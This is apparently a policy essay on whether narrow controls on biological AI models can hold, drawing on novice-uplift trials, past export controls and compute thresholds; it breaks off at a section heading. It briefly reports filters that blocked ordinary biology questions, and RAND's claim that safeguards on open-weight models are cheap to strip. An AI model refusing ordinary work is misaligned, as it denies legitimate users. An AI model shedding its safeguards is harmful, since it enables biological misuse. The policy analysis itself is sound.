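Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems from eight collections, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Some participants could use leading chatbots of mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Ten participants without a scientific background switched between the two conditions, and the other 47 stayed in one. The chatbots raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, a roughly three-and-a-half-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues' figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds.

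Novices with chatbots also beat experts without them on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On a test of practical virology problems, the novices with chatbots scored 28 per cent, the experts 22 per cent and the novices without chatbots 5 per cent. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, though, which may have lowered their scores. The chatbots often did better alone than when novices used them.

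In one collection, on designing a virology experiment, the chatbots made no significant difference. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which they suspect removed most of the chatbots' advantage. If they are right, the chatbots helped elsewhere mainly by finding and explaining what experts had already published.

Almost 90 per cent of the chatbot users did not indicate any difficulty with the safeguards. Developers have since tightened them. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions.

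*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading chatbots with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, they worked without guidance on five tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

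Only four of the 77 people with chatbots succeeded (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), and the difference was not statistically significant. The chatbot group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group, but this fell just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

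The trial doesn't show that chatbots are useless in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent in the two groups, but so few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a considerable benefit, but probably not a tenfold one. The participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

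The two studies suggest that in mid-2025 a general-purpose model could give a novice much of an expert's knowledge but little of an expert's lab skill. This weakens the claim that chatbots alone had opened a route to biological weapons. It also offers little support for narrow controls, since a novice who can't grow cells can't use a biological AI model's designs. Neither study tested chatbots with trained biologists, who already have the lab skills and might gain more from the knowledge.

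The coverage objection also concerns open-weight models. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, tested several of them for biosecurity risks in 2026. Steph Guerra, who leads the institute's work on AI and biotechnology, says that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She gives no figures, so there could still be a meaningful gap in capabilities. If she is right, filters on closed models do little to stop anyone who can run and modify an open one.

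Guerra also says that getting information from a model is one small step towards an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the weapon, and could be stopped at each stage. RAND therefore recommends several layers of defence, including DNA order screening. If most of the difficulty lies in these later stages, controls on any kind of AI model can remove only part of the threat.

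### What the narrow tools can still do

A narrow control is worth more if biological AI models can do things that chatbots can't. The best evidence of this comes from work on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The Hindustan Times reports that in August 2026, Stanford University and the Arc Institute said generative AI had helped compose a complete working genome for the first time. They used Evo 1 and Evo 2, language models trained on genomes instead of ordinary text. Sixteen of the designs became phages that infected and killed *E. coli*.

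The phages are an early example of the design ability that Sandbrink expected from narrow tools. Neither of the novice studies asked a general-purpose model to compose a genome that works in a living cell. Phages don't endanger people, though, and designing one doesn't show that anyone could design a human virus. The phages also weaken the case for relying mainly on chip controls. The same report describes how a fairly small model can do this kind of work if it has learned from detailed biological data, and controls on large numbers of advanced chips would probably miss such a model.

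Guerra worries about such tools as well. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), she says that most of the dangerous thresholds in biology have not yet been crossed. She is more concerned about open-source tools and data, including those from universities, than about those of drug companies, which already restrict access.

The advantage of narrow tools may not last. Anthropic says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. The company is describing its own product, and it doesn't mention designing genomes. But if general-purpose models become able to do what Evo does, the strongest reason for a separate rule on biological models will disappear.

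### How much would a narrow control remove?

The effect of narrow controls depends heavily on substitution, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that without any controls, AI-assisted biological attacks would cause 100 units of expected harm over some period: 15 from people using only biological AI models, 50 from people using only general-purpose models, and 35 from people using both.

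Now suppose that a narrow control keeps biological AI models away from every attacker. It affects the first and last groups, which account for 50 units. Some of those attackers give up, and others carry on with a general-purpose model. Let *N* be the harm through narrow tools alone and *B* the harm through both together. Let *s* be the share of that harm whose would-be authors switch, and *d* the harm they can still do, as a fraction of what they would have done before. The control then removes

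(*N* + *B*) × (1 − *s* × *d*).

The table gives the result for biology with two values of *d*. The last column is for hacking, where narrow tools alone account for 2 units, general-purpose models alone for 95, and both together for 3.

| Share who switch | Biology, switchers do equal harm | Biology, switchers do a fifth of the harm | Hacking, switchers do equal harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 5 |
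| A quarter | 37.5 | 47.5 | 3.75 |
| Half | 25 | 45 | 2.5 |
| Three quarters | 12.5 | 42.5 | 1.25 |
| All | 0 | 40 | 0 |

If a chatbot is as good as the restricted tool, the control's value falls steadily to zero as attackers switch to the chatbot. If the tool makes possible a far worse weapon than a chatbot could, the control removes 40 units even when every attacker switches, because they all end up with something less deadly. Judging a narrow control therefore requires knowing both how many attackers would switch and what they would lose by switching. The novice trials don't measure that loss. For hacking, the control removes at most 5 units, whatever the attackers do.

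The table favours narrow controls by assuming that no attacker already has the tool. If people responsible for 60 per cent of the affected harm had downloaded it before the rule took effect, every figure would fall by 60 per cent, so 25 units would become 10.

### Why the objection leads to a wider rule

If half of the affected attackers switch to general-purpose models and do as much harm as before, the control removes 25 of the 100 units and 75 remain. All 75 now involve general-purpose models. Of these, 50 always came from those models alone, and 25 come from the attackers who switched. Before the control, 85 of the 100 units involved general-purpose models. As long as the narrow rule keeps the restricted tools away from attackers, all the remaining harm will come through general-purpose models, however many attackers switch. Officials looking for the next thing to restrict will therefore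 arrive at general-purpose models, whether the rule removed half the threat or none of it.

Anyone who supported the narrow rule in order to prevent an engineered pandemic has the same reason to act on the remaining 75 units. The rule therefore fails the first of the three tests, which is that the reason for a rule should not extend beyond what the rule covers. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted this when they warned that a government trying to keep a capability scarce would go from one source of it to the next. Advocates of nonproliferation agree with them that the narrow rule leaves a gap, but want to close it, while Kapoor and Narayanan see the gap as a reason to be wary of adopting the narrow rule in the first place.

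The harms of widening the rule could still outweigh the benefits. Suppose that extending it to general-purpose models would prevent another 60 units of harm but cause 80 through lost research, competition and privacy. Someone could then fully accept the coverage objection and still prefer the narrow rule. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably dispute the figure of 80. They want companies to block dangerous requests, leave the rest of the model available, and give verified researchers more access. For a closed model, this may do fairly little harm, since a pathogen filter wouldn't affect a customer who wants help with a spreadsheet.

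Blocking just one dangerous ability is much harder with an open-weight model. Guerra says it is unclear whether developers will ever build safeguards that withstand tampering. Until they do, the surest way to withhold a dangerous ability that a model has already learned is to withhold its weights, and with them everything else the model can do. The proposed ban on publishing models with expert-level virology skills is aimed only at virology, but it would also keep people from downloading those models to write software or translate a letter.

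## Have narrow controls on other technologies stayed narrow?

Decades of government controls on dangerous technologies provide a test of both sides' predictions. If critics of narrow AI controls are right, older controls should have grown whenever people found ways around them. Some did, but US controls on encryption shrank, and the US list of dangerous pathogens has changed fairly little in over twenty years.

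### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War the United States classed all encryption as a munition, which was reasonable when almost nobody but soldiers and spies wanted it. An exporter needed a separate licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Diffie and Landau explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that officials could refuse a licence even if the buyer could easily get the same equipment elsewhere.

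Once banks and software companies needed encryption too, officials looked for a way to tell civilian products from military ones. They chose the strength of the encryption, which Diffie and Landau compare to sorting guns by calibre. Strength depends on the length of the key, measured in bits, because every extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department agreed with the software company RSA Data Security that exporters could get quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could try every 40-bit key in about a month. Trying every 56-bit key would have taken it 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536, times as long, over 5,000 years.

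Key length did well on the second of the three tests, whether officials can tell which side of the line a case falls on, because anyone can count bits. It did badly on the other two. The limit was meant to keep foreign messages readable, but the key length the NSA could break increased with every generation of computers. A key long enough to protect a large bank transfer was also long enough to protect a military secret. And foreign buyers who couldn't get long keys from American companies could increasingly get them elsewhere.

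The limit also affected people inside the United States, where Congress had never restricted encryption. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and found it expensive to maintain two versions of a product, so it often sold the weak version at home too. Diffie and Landau think officials came to value export controls at least as much for this effect as for keeping encryption from foreigners.

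Encryption is a fairly clear example of US officials trying to widen a control for most of a decade and failing. *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) describes the Clipper chip of 1993, which would have given telephones strong encryption while the government kept a copy of every chip's key. Companies and civil liberties groups objected, and in 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw in the design. Officials then tried to persuade companies to set up similar systems themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, from 1996 a manufacturer could export 56-bit products if it agreed to develop a way of recovering keys within two years. The government dropped that condition in 1998.

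Meanwhile the original control shrank. In December 1996 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Banks got easier terms in 1997, and insurers, hospitals and online merchants got them in 1998. The largest change was the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which allowed companies to export keys of any length to private customers everywhere except seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism. Companies could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. Anyone who posted open-source encryption code on the internet only had to tell the Bureau where it was, and could do so by email.

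Officials still reviewed most products once before export, and companies needed a licence to sell more specialised products to foreign governments. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's second rule titled *Revisions to Encryption Items* removed the distinction between government and private customers for the European Union and eight other countries.

The export rules came under many pressures at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Kehl and colleagues cite a June 1999 study that found over 500 foreign companies in nearly 70 countries making or distributing encryption products comparable in quality to American ones. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had written a free email encryption program, PGP, with keys far longer than the rules allowed. Federal prosecutors investigated him but dropped the investigation. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book,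 in a typeface that scanners could easily read, and the government did not object. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption algorithm online, persuaded a federal appeals court in 1999 that the licensing rules violated free speech, although the court later withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place.

A bill to relax the controls also got through five House committees in 1999, though the Congressional Research Service notes that two of them had made it significantly more restrictive. The Clinton administration announced its own relaxation before the full House could vote. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mostly to the internet, together with open-source software. The old rules depended on every program having a manufacturer whom officials could hold responsible, so they worked badly on loose groups of programmers around the world.

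The relaxation of encryption controls lasted. Diffie and Landau argue in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the attacks of September 2001 did not reverse it, although a reversal would have fit the theory that governments expand their powers in crises. Twenty years later, encryption was still on the US control list, under the narrower controls.

### Hacking tools and bomb-making instructions

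The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2015) that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, then apply the lists through their own laws. In December 2013 they added tools for "intrusion software", roughly meaning software that gets past a device's defences to take data or change how the device runs. The new controls covered systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the know-how for developing it. They did not cover the intrusion software itself, so people would not violate them by carrying an infected phone across a border.

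Some sellers reacted immediately. Just Security reported that VUPEN, a company that sold ways to exploit unknown software flaws, said it would now supply only approved government agencies in approved countries. If it did, the control had some of its intended effect before it was widely known.

The trouble began in May 2015, when the United States proposed writing the control into its own regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. The draft covered products that companies use to test their own networks by attacking them, as well as unpublished research on software flaws. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that could exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker, and they could demand parts of an applicant's source code.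 The Bureau said it did not know what effect the rule would have and asked the public.

The Bureau's proposed rule received almost 300 comments. Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the text was overbroad and vague, and that the Bureau's published answers to common questions had fixed neither problem. In a hypothetical case, a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's software and writes a short program to prove it. The program also shows how to attack the software, so she might have needed a licence to send it to the only company able to fix the flaw.

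According to WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018), the US government typically adopts Wassenaar's amendments, often after changing the wording. With the intrusion software controls, it instead asked the other states to change the agreement. Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* reports that a House committee had criticised the Commerce Department, and that in March 2016 the Secretary of Commerce promised to try to get the controls removed altogether.

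The other states kept the controls but narrowed them in December 2017. The Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021) lists three main changes. The text on hardware and software now refers to "command and control", so that it fits malicious tools more closely. Know-how is exempt if people exchange it to report a flaw or respond to an attack. Products that only deliver ordinary software updates are also exempt. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who worked on the new wording, told CyberScoop that people doing this defensive work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence.

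The US rule that followed was much milder than the 2015 draft. It allows exports to most countries without a licence, with restrictions on governments and some private customers in countries that worry the United States. It withdraws that permission if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool to break into a system without its owner's consent. The rule does not cover software that anyone can download. It took effect in March 2022, following a delay recorded in Mohawk Global's *Interim Rule for New Cybersecurity Export Controls Delayed to March* (2022). This was more than eight years after the Wassenaar states agreed on the original control.

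Attackers and defenders use the same tools, so the broad version, which defined tools by what they could do, covered both. The later text depends much more on who receives a tool and why. The broad version would have hurt experts, many of them at large companies, and the Bureau asked for their objections before enforcing anything. A rule issued in an emergency might not have given them that chance. It is less clear whether the narrower rule keeps spyware from anyone. In November 2021 the Commerce Department restricted exports to NSO Group by adding the company to a list. NSO Group makes spyware in Israel, which isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

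The law on bomb-making instructions followed a similar course. After the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet, according to Kapoor and Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A chemistry teacher with a website might have broken such a law. The version Congress passed in 1999 applies to people who intend their instructions to help someone commit a violent federal crime, or who know that the recipient plans to use them for one. It covers weapons of mass destruction as well as bombs, so the United States already has a law against deliberately helping someone make a biological weapon. It does not cover people who publish dangerous instructions without such intent or knowledge.

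### Dangerous pathogens

In 1995 an American microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, Larry Wayne Harris, ordered plague bacteria by post. Having them was not illegal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for what he had told the supplier. Congress responded in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996 by requiring the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, now called select agents, and to regulate their transfer. Laboratories had to register if they sent or received these agents, but not if they only kept ones they already had.

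That gap lasted until somebody posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people. The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 required anyone who possessed or used a listed agent to register, ordered background checks on the staff who handle them, and gave the agriculture department its own list for animal and plant diseases. By the definition of scope creep used here, this was a large extension of the original rule. The reason for it was the same as before, though, and it had made little sense to track plague bacteria in the post but not in the laboratory.

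The number of listed agents has not kept growing. The 2002 Act requires the departments to review their lists at least every two years and to consider, among other things, how contagious an agent is, how badly it harms people, and whether treatments or vaccines exist. In 2012 the departments added the SARS virus and two newly discovered haemorrhagic fever viruses, and removed several agents, including the fungi that cause valley fever. They also tightened security for a small group of the most dangerous agents, such as Ebola and anthrax. In 2021 they added certain artificial hybrids of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. In early 2025 they removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that infect cattle and other animals. Livestock researchers had complained for years that the listing made it harder to develop vaccines.

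Removals show that the criteria can count against listing a pathogen. An official who proposes to take a bacterium off the list can point to a treatment, or to vaccine research that the listing has held up. The list also has natural units, because a laboratory either has *Brucella abortus* or doesn't. The criteria alone don't produce a sharp line, though, because risk varies gradually from one pathogen to another.

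The list covers only part of the threat. Anthrax occurs in soil, and plague infects wild rodents in the American West. The FBI eventually concluded that the anthrax letters came from a scientist with legitimate access to the bacteria at an army biodefence laboratory. If so, registration would not have stopped him, though closer checks on staff might have. The list has stayed fairly stable even though its protection is far from complete, which suggests that poor coverage doesn't always force a control to grow. Perhaps most people never expected the list to provide full protection on its own.

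### Nuclear goods

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which in 1978 published a list of goods that its members would export only under international inspection. The list covered nuclear material and equipment "especially designed or prepared" for making or processing it, such as reactor vessels and parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium.

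This boundary was attractive because hardly anyone outside a nuclear programme wants a reactor vessel, so the reason for the control seemed to apply only to items on the list. But a country can make its own specialised equipment if it can buy the right machine tools and materials, which have many ordinary uses. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had bought many such goods for a secret weapons programme, many of them from companies in the Group's member states.

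In 1992 the Group added a separate list of dual-use goods. Members were to require export licences for these goods and refuse a sale if there was an unacceptable risk that the buyer would use them in a weapons programme. The list includes machine tools, carbon fibre and strong metals, with detailed specifications. For example, it covers aluminium alloy in tubes or solid cylinders only if the metal can reach a tensile strength of 460 megapascals and the piece is more than 75 millimetres across, so it doesn't affect ladder manufacturers. In 2004, after the exposure of the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, the Group agreed that members should be able to stop exports of unlisted goods that might be meant for a weapons programme.

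Of the six cases, this one comes closest to what critics of narrow AI controls predict. The first list had a good rationale but covered too little. A determined buyer switched to goods that weren't on it, and the suppliers extended their controls to ordinary industrial products. Still, the wider controls did not spread to manufacturing as a whole. Their technical specifications exclude most products, and officials can license the rest.

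The list also limits what individual governments do in its name. In the same 2015 proposal that alarmed security researchers, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected an entry that had put a nuclear label on certain computer software. The Bureau's practice was to require a licence on nuclear grounds for goods on the suppliers' dual-use list, and that software wasn't on it. The correction was small, but it would have been harder to make if the control had covered anything "useful for nuclear purposes".

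### Advanced chips

The US controls on AI chips grew faster. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful chips, and some of the equipment for making them, to China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the general approach as a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict controls on a few important technologies and open trade in the rest.

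The original rule covered chips that passed two thresholds, one for computing power and one for the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading manufacturer, soon offered Chinese customers versions of its best chips that computed almost as well but exchanged data more slowly. In October 2023 the Department dropped the data-speed threshold and set new thresholds that covered these versions. It also extended the licensing rule to about 40 more countries, partly to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through them. In December 2024 it also restricted the fast memory that AI chips depend on.

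Some of these changes seem to maintain the original control rather than expand it. If the purpose was to keep a certain amount of computing power from China, it made obvious sense to include a chip redesigned to fall just under the threshold. The next rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, went much further and set up a worldwide licensing system. The Biden administration published it in January 2025, a week before leaving office.

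Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the rule's three tiers of countries. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps that they could raise by meeting security standards or reaching an agreement with Washington. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could not buy the chips at all. The rule was also the first to restrict the export of model weights. Developers could not send embargoed countries the weights of a closed model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the allied countries could store those weights, and only in data centres that met strict security standards.

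A control that began with exports of a few chips to one country had reached general-purpose AI models in a little over two years. The same agency wrote the chip and model rules under the same legal powers, as one would expect if a first control makes later ones easier to adopt. The immediate burden was probably small. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the libertarian Cato Institute told Reason that every model then in existence fell below the threshold (*Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*). But models soon reach computing-power thresholds, and few people have a reason to fight a rule that affects nobody when officials adopt it.

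The opposition was mainly to the rule's chip controls. Seven Republican senators asked the Commerce Secretary to withdraw the rule, arguing that it would push other countries towards cheap Chinese alternatives. In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule and write a simpler one. It kept the older controls on China but loosened them too. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip well above the old limits, to approved Chinese customers.

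The part about model weights exempted open-weight models, so a developer that needed a licence to store its model in a foreign data centre could have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights. The encryption rule of 2000 and the hacking-tools rule of 2021 contain similar exemptions, which treat published code more leniently. People who want AI to stay open can cite all three exemptions as precedents. But the exemption for open-weight models leaves out the models that advocates of nonproliferation worry about most.

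### Why some controls grew and others shrank

The table sorts the cases by outcome. Some controls changed direction, so the third column gives the dates.

| Control | First boundary | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | All encryption, later keys over 40 bits | Narrowed, 1996 to 2000 | Foreign and free alternatives, with pressure from business, Congress and the courts |
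| Hacking tools | Tools and know-how for intrusion software | Narrowed, 2017 | Defenders needed the same tools and objected before the US rule took effect |
| Bomb-making instructions | Any such information online | Narrowed before passage, 1999 | A requirement of knowledge or intent replaced a ban on the information itself |
| Dangerous pathogens | Transfers of listed agents | Widened in 2002, roughly held since | The anthrax letters, then regular reviews that also removed agents |
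| Nuclear goods | Specially designed equipment | Widened, 1992 and 2004 | Iraq's purchases of ordinary industrial goods, then the Khan network |
| AI chips | The most powerful chips, for China | Widened, 2023 to January 2025, then partly withdrawn | Redesigned chips and indirect sales, then a new administration and objections from industry |

Evasion helped expand both the nuclear and the chip controls. When officials discovered that buyers had found a way around a rule, they extended the rule to cover the workaround. This supports the argument that enforcing a narrow control creates a need for broader ones. But people evaded the encryption controls at least as thoroughly, and the government gave up on those controls instead of extending them.

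The difference seems to lie largely in whether officials could restrict the alternatives to the controlled products. Iraq's machine tools came from factories in a limited number of industrial countries, most of which already belonged to the suppliers' group or could join it. Nvidia's redesigned chips came from a single American company. By contrast, the alternatives to American encryption came from hundreds of foreign companies and from volunteers who gave their programs away. To restrict these, the United States would have needed cooperation from governments that did not want to restrict encryption, and a way to remove software from the internet.

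It also matters whom a wider rule burdens. Tighter controls on high-strength aluminium affect a modest number of exporters, who can usually get a licence. Controls on encryption threatened nearly every company that hoped to sell online. The draft rule on hacking tools would have burdened the people who protect other companies' computers, and they could explain in detail what would go wrong.

The history of encryption controls suggests that Kapoor and Narayanan may be right about the early stages of expansion and less so about the later ones. A government can extend a rule from one American company's closed models to another's, and it can probably stop its own developers from publishing weights. If capable open-weight models keep arriving from developers abroad, it will be in roughly the position the Clinton administration was in in 1999. It could try to block downloads and punish possession,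 or it could conclude, as that administration did, that the control mostly handicaps its own companies. The precedent doesn't guarantee the second outcome, because a government frightened of a pandemic might accept harms that it would not have accepted to keep reading foreign messages.

### What the controls that held have in common

The pathogen list has changed only modestly since 2002. The nuclear suppliers' dual-use list has kept its basic design since 1992, and the relaxed encryption rules have lasted since 2000. All three came after an earlier boundary had failed. Officials had first regulated the shipping of pathogens but not their possession, and specialised nuclear equipment but not the tools for making it. They had also restricted long encryption keys regardless of who wanted them. These cases give little reason to expect the first version of an AI control to last without being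 tightened or loosened.

The later versions name specific organisms, give the strength and diameter of metal parts, or distinguish a widely sold product from one made to a foreign government's special order. They also give most users a way to continue their work. A microbiologist can register, a tool manufacturer can apply for a licence, and a software company can submit its product for a single review. If the only options had been a complete ban or no rule, more of these users would probably have fought to abolish the control.

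Regular revision also helped, but only where officials were willing to narrow the controls as well as widen them. The chip controls were revised several times in three years, and until a new administration took over, nearly every revision widened them. The health and agriculture departments have to justify their lists against published criteria, and researchers who work with a listed organism will tell them when it no longer belongs there. No comparable group monitors a computing-power threshold that no existing model has reached.

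Six cases can't establish how often narrow controls spread. Even if they were a random sample, with the nuclear and chip controls counted as the two that widened, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 4 to 78 per cent. The sample isn't random, though. These controls are well known partly because people fought over them, while people rarely write the history of a rule that has gone undisputed for forty years. The cases also aren't independent, since the same part of the Commerce Department, under two names, handled encryption, hacking tools and chips.

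The count also depends on the starting date chosen for each case. The pathogen control has widened since 1996 but not since 2002. Encryption looks like a win for openness from 1992 onwards, but in 1994, when the US government was promoting the Clipper chip and investigating Zimmermann, a writer could have cited it as proof that export controls lead to surveillance at home. At most, these cases show that each outcome is possible and suggest which conditions favour it. They do count against the claim that narrow controls always grow, since one clear exception is enough for that.

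### The cost of copying

The largest difference between AI models and most of these technologies is that software costs almost nothing to copy. A laboratory has to grow bacteria and keep them alive. Aluminium tubes have weight and go through customs, and a smuggler who sells an advanced chip no longer has it. Officials who miss one shipment can still stop the next, but if they miss one release of a model's weights, they have in effect missed all of them. The nuclear and pathogen controls are therefore poor precedents for a rule on open weights, even though they are the ones advocates of tighter controls would most like to imitate.

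Encryption is the closest match, though an imperfect one. A capable programmer could write a strong encryption program at home, as Zimmermann did, whereas training a leading general-purpose model takes a lot of money and a very large number of chips. A government therefore has fewer places to watch before a model's release than it had with encryption, but about as little control afterwards. Smaller biological AI models are more like Zimmermann's program because many academic groups can make them. Encryption also spread to millions of people who benefited from the protection it gave them. Few people outside laboratories would miss a virus-design model, so a coalition like the one that defeated the encryption controls might never form to defend it.

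Easy copying also makes mistakes harder to correct. If the health department removes *Brucella* from its list and regrets it, it can relist the bacteria, and laboratories that hold them will have to register again. An official who permits the release of a model's weights cannot regain control of the copies by relisting the model. She therefore has reason to keep a model on the restricted list if she doubts it is safe to release. Removals have kept the pathogen list from growing, but they would be rarer on a list of AI models.

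## Can a line around biological models and data hold?

Biology is probably the easiest place to try a narrow AI control, because specialist biological models have few users and learn from a recognisable kind of data. In 2023, the United States set a threshold based on computing power. The two leading designs of 2026 focus on the most dangerous data and on the people who use biological tools.

### A threshold a thousand times lower

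President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations (single calculations, such as an addition). The threshold was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as genomes. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a month-long training run would need about 100,000 chips to reach the general threshold and about 100 to reach the biological one.

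According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), a company above either threshold had to tell the government what it was training, how it protected the weights and how the model performed in safety tests, including tests of whether it made biological weapons easier to develop. The company could still publish the model, so this was a mild control.

The order doesn't explain why the biological threshold was lower. The most likely reason is that biological models need less computing power than large language models, as *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) points out. A single threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> could have missed them. For example, ESM3, a family of protein models from the company EvolutionaryScale, took 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, according to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith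 and colleagues, 2026). That is about a hundredth of the general threshold but ten times the biological one.

They attribute that figure to the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters (weights), but it fits the largest, which has 98 billion, much better. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or small unit of data. One pass through ESM3's 771 billion tokens would then take about 6.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations for the smallest model and 4.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the largest. The smallest would have needed about 15 passes to reach even the biological threshold. The order would therefore probably have covered the largest model, which EvolutionaryScale kept on its own servers, but not the smallest, which is the only one anyone can download.

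The word "primarily" left another gap. A developer whose training data was 40 per cent genomes and 60 per cent scientific text could have claimed that the general threshold applied, even if its model learned as much about viruses as one trained mostly on genomes. Epoch AI's survey *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* also points to potential gaps in the order.

The order could have tested critics' prediction that narrow controls spread, because it directed the Commerce Department to update the thresholds regularly, and officials could have lowered them without a vote in Congress. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed quarterly reports for models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and left biological models to a separate survey.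 President Trump revoked the order four months later, so it is unknown whether the biological threshold would have come to cover more models. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a later executive order renewed another of the revoked order's biological measures, which used federal research funding to promote the screening of DNA orders.

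### Europe's gap runs the other way

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) notes that the EU AI Act mentions biological risk among the "systemic risks" that general-purpose models may pose. Companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, but GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that they have considerable discretion over how to evaluate it. These duties may not cover a specialist biological model, because they apply only to models that count as general-purpose.

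The Act defines a model as general-purpose if it shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It doesn't specify whether those tasks can all be within biology. ESM3 can design new proteins, predict their shapes and suggest their functions. One of the Act's explanatory recitals also suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should qualify.

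The European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission reasons that no other kind of output gives a model such a wide range of abilities. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not appear to meaningfully regulate ESM3. According to Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law for Now*, the guidelines essentially limit the category to large language models. The language criterion is fairly easy to apply, but it has little to do with biological danger, because being unable to generate language doesn't make a protein-design model any safer.

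The guidelines aren't binding. Qureshi and colleagues suggest four ways to close the gap. The Commission could designate ESM3 as a systemic risk, which it has the power to do for models below the automatic threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It could rewrite the guidelines. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model can be classed as a systemic risk without being general-purpose. The EU could also add biological models to its export controls or cover them in biotechnology law. These changes would widen the rules by very different amounts. If the Commission dropped the language criterion, a large weather model might count as general-purpose, whereas a biotechnology law would leave weather models alone.

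A rule can therefore spread from general-purpose models to specialist ones, as well as the reverse, which critics usually fear. Whether it should in Europe depends on how dangerous the specialist models are. Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, but they worked from the model's documentation, ran no experiments, and call their ratings subjective. They cite *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* for the opposing view that today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk.

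### From models to the data they learn from

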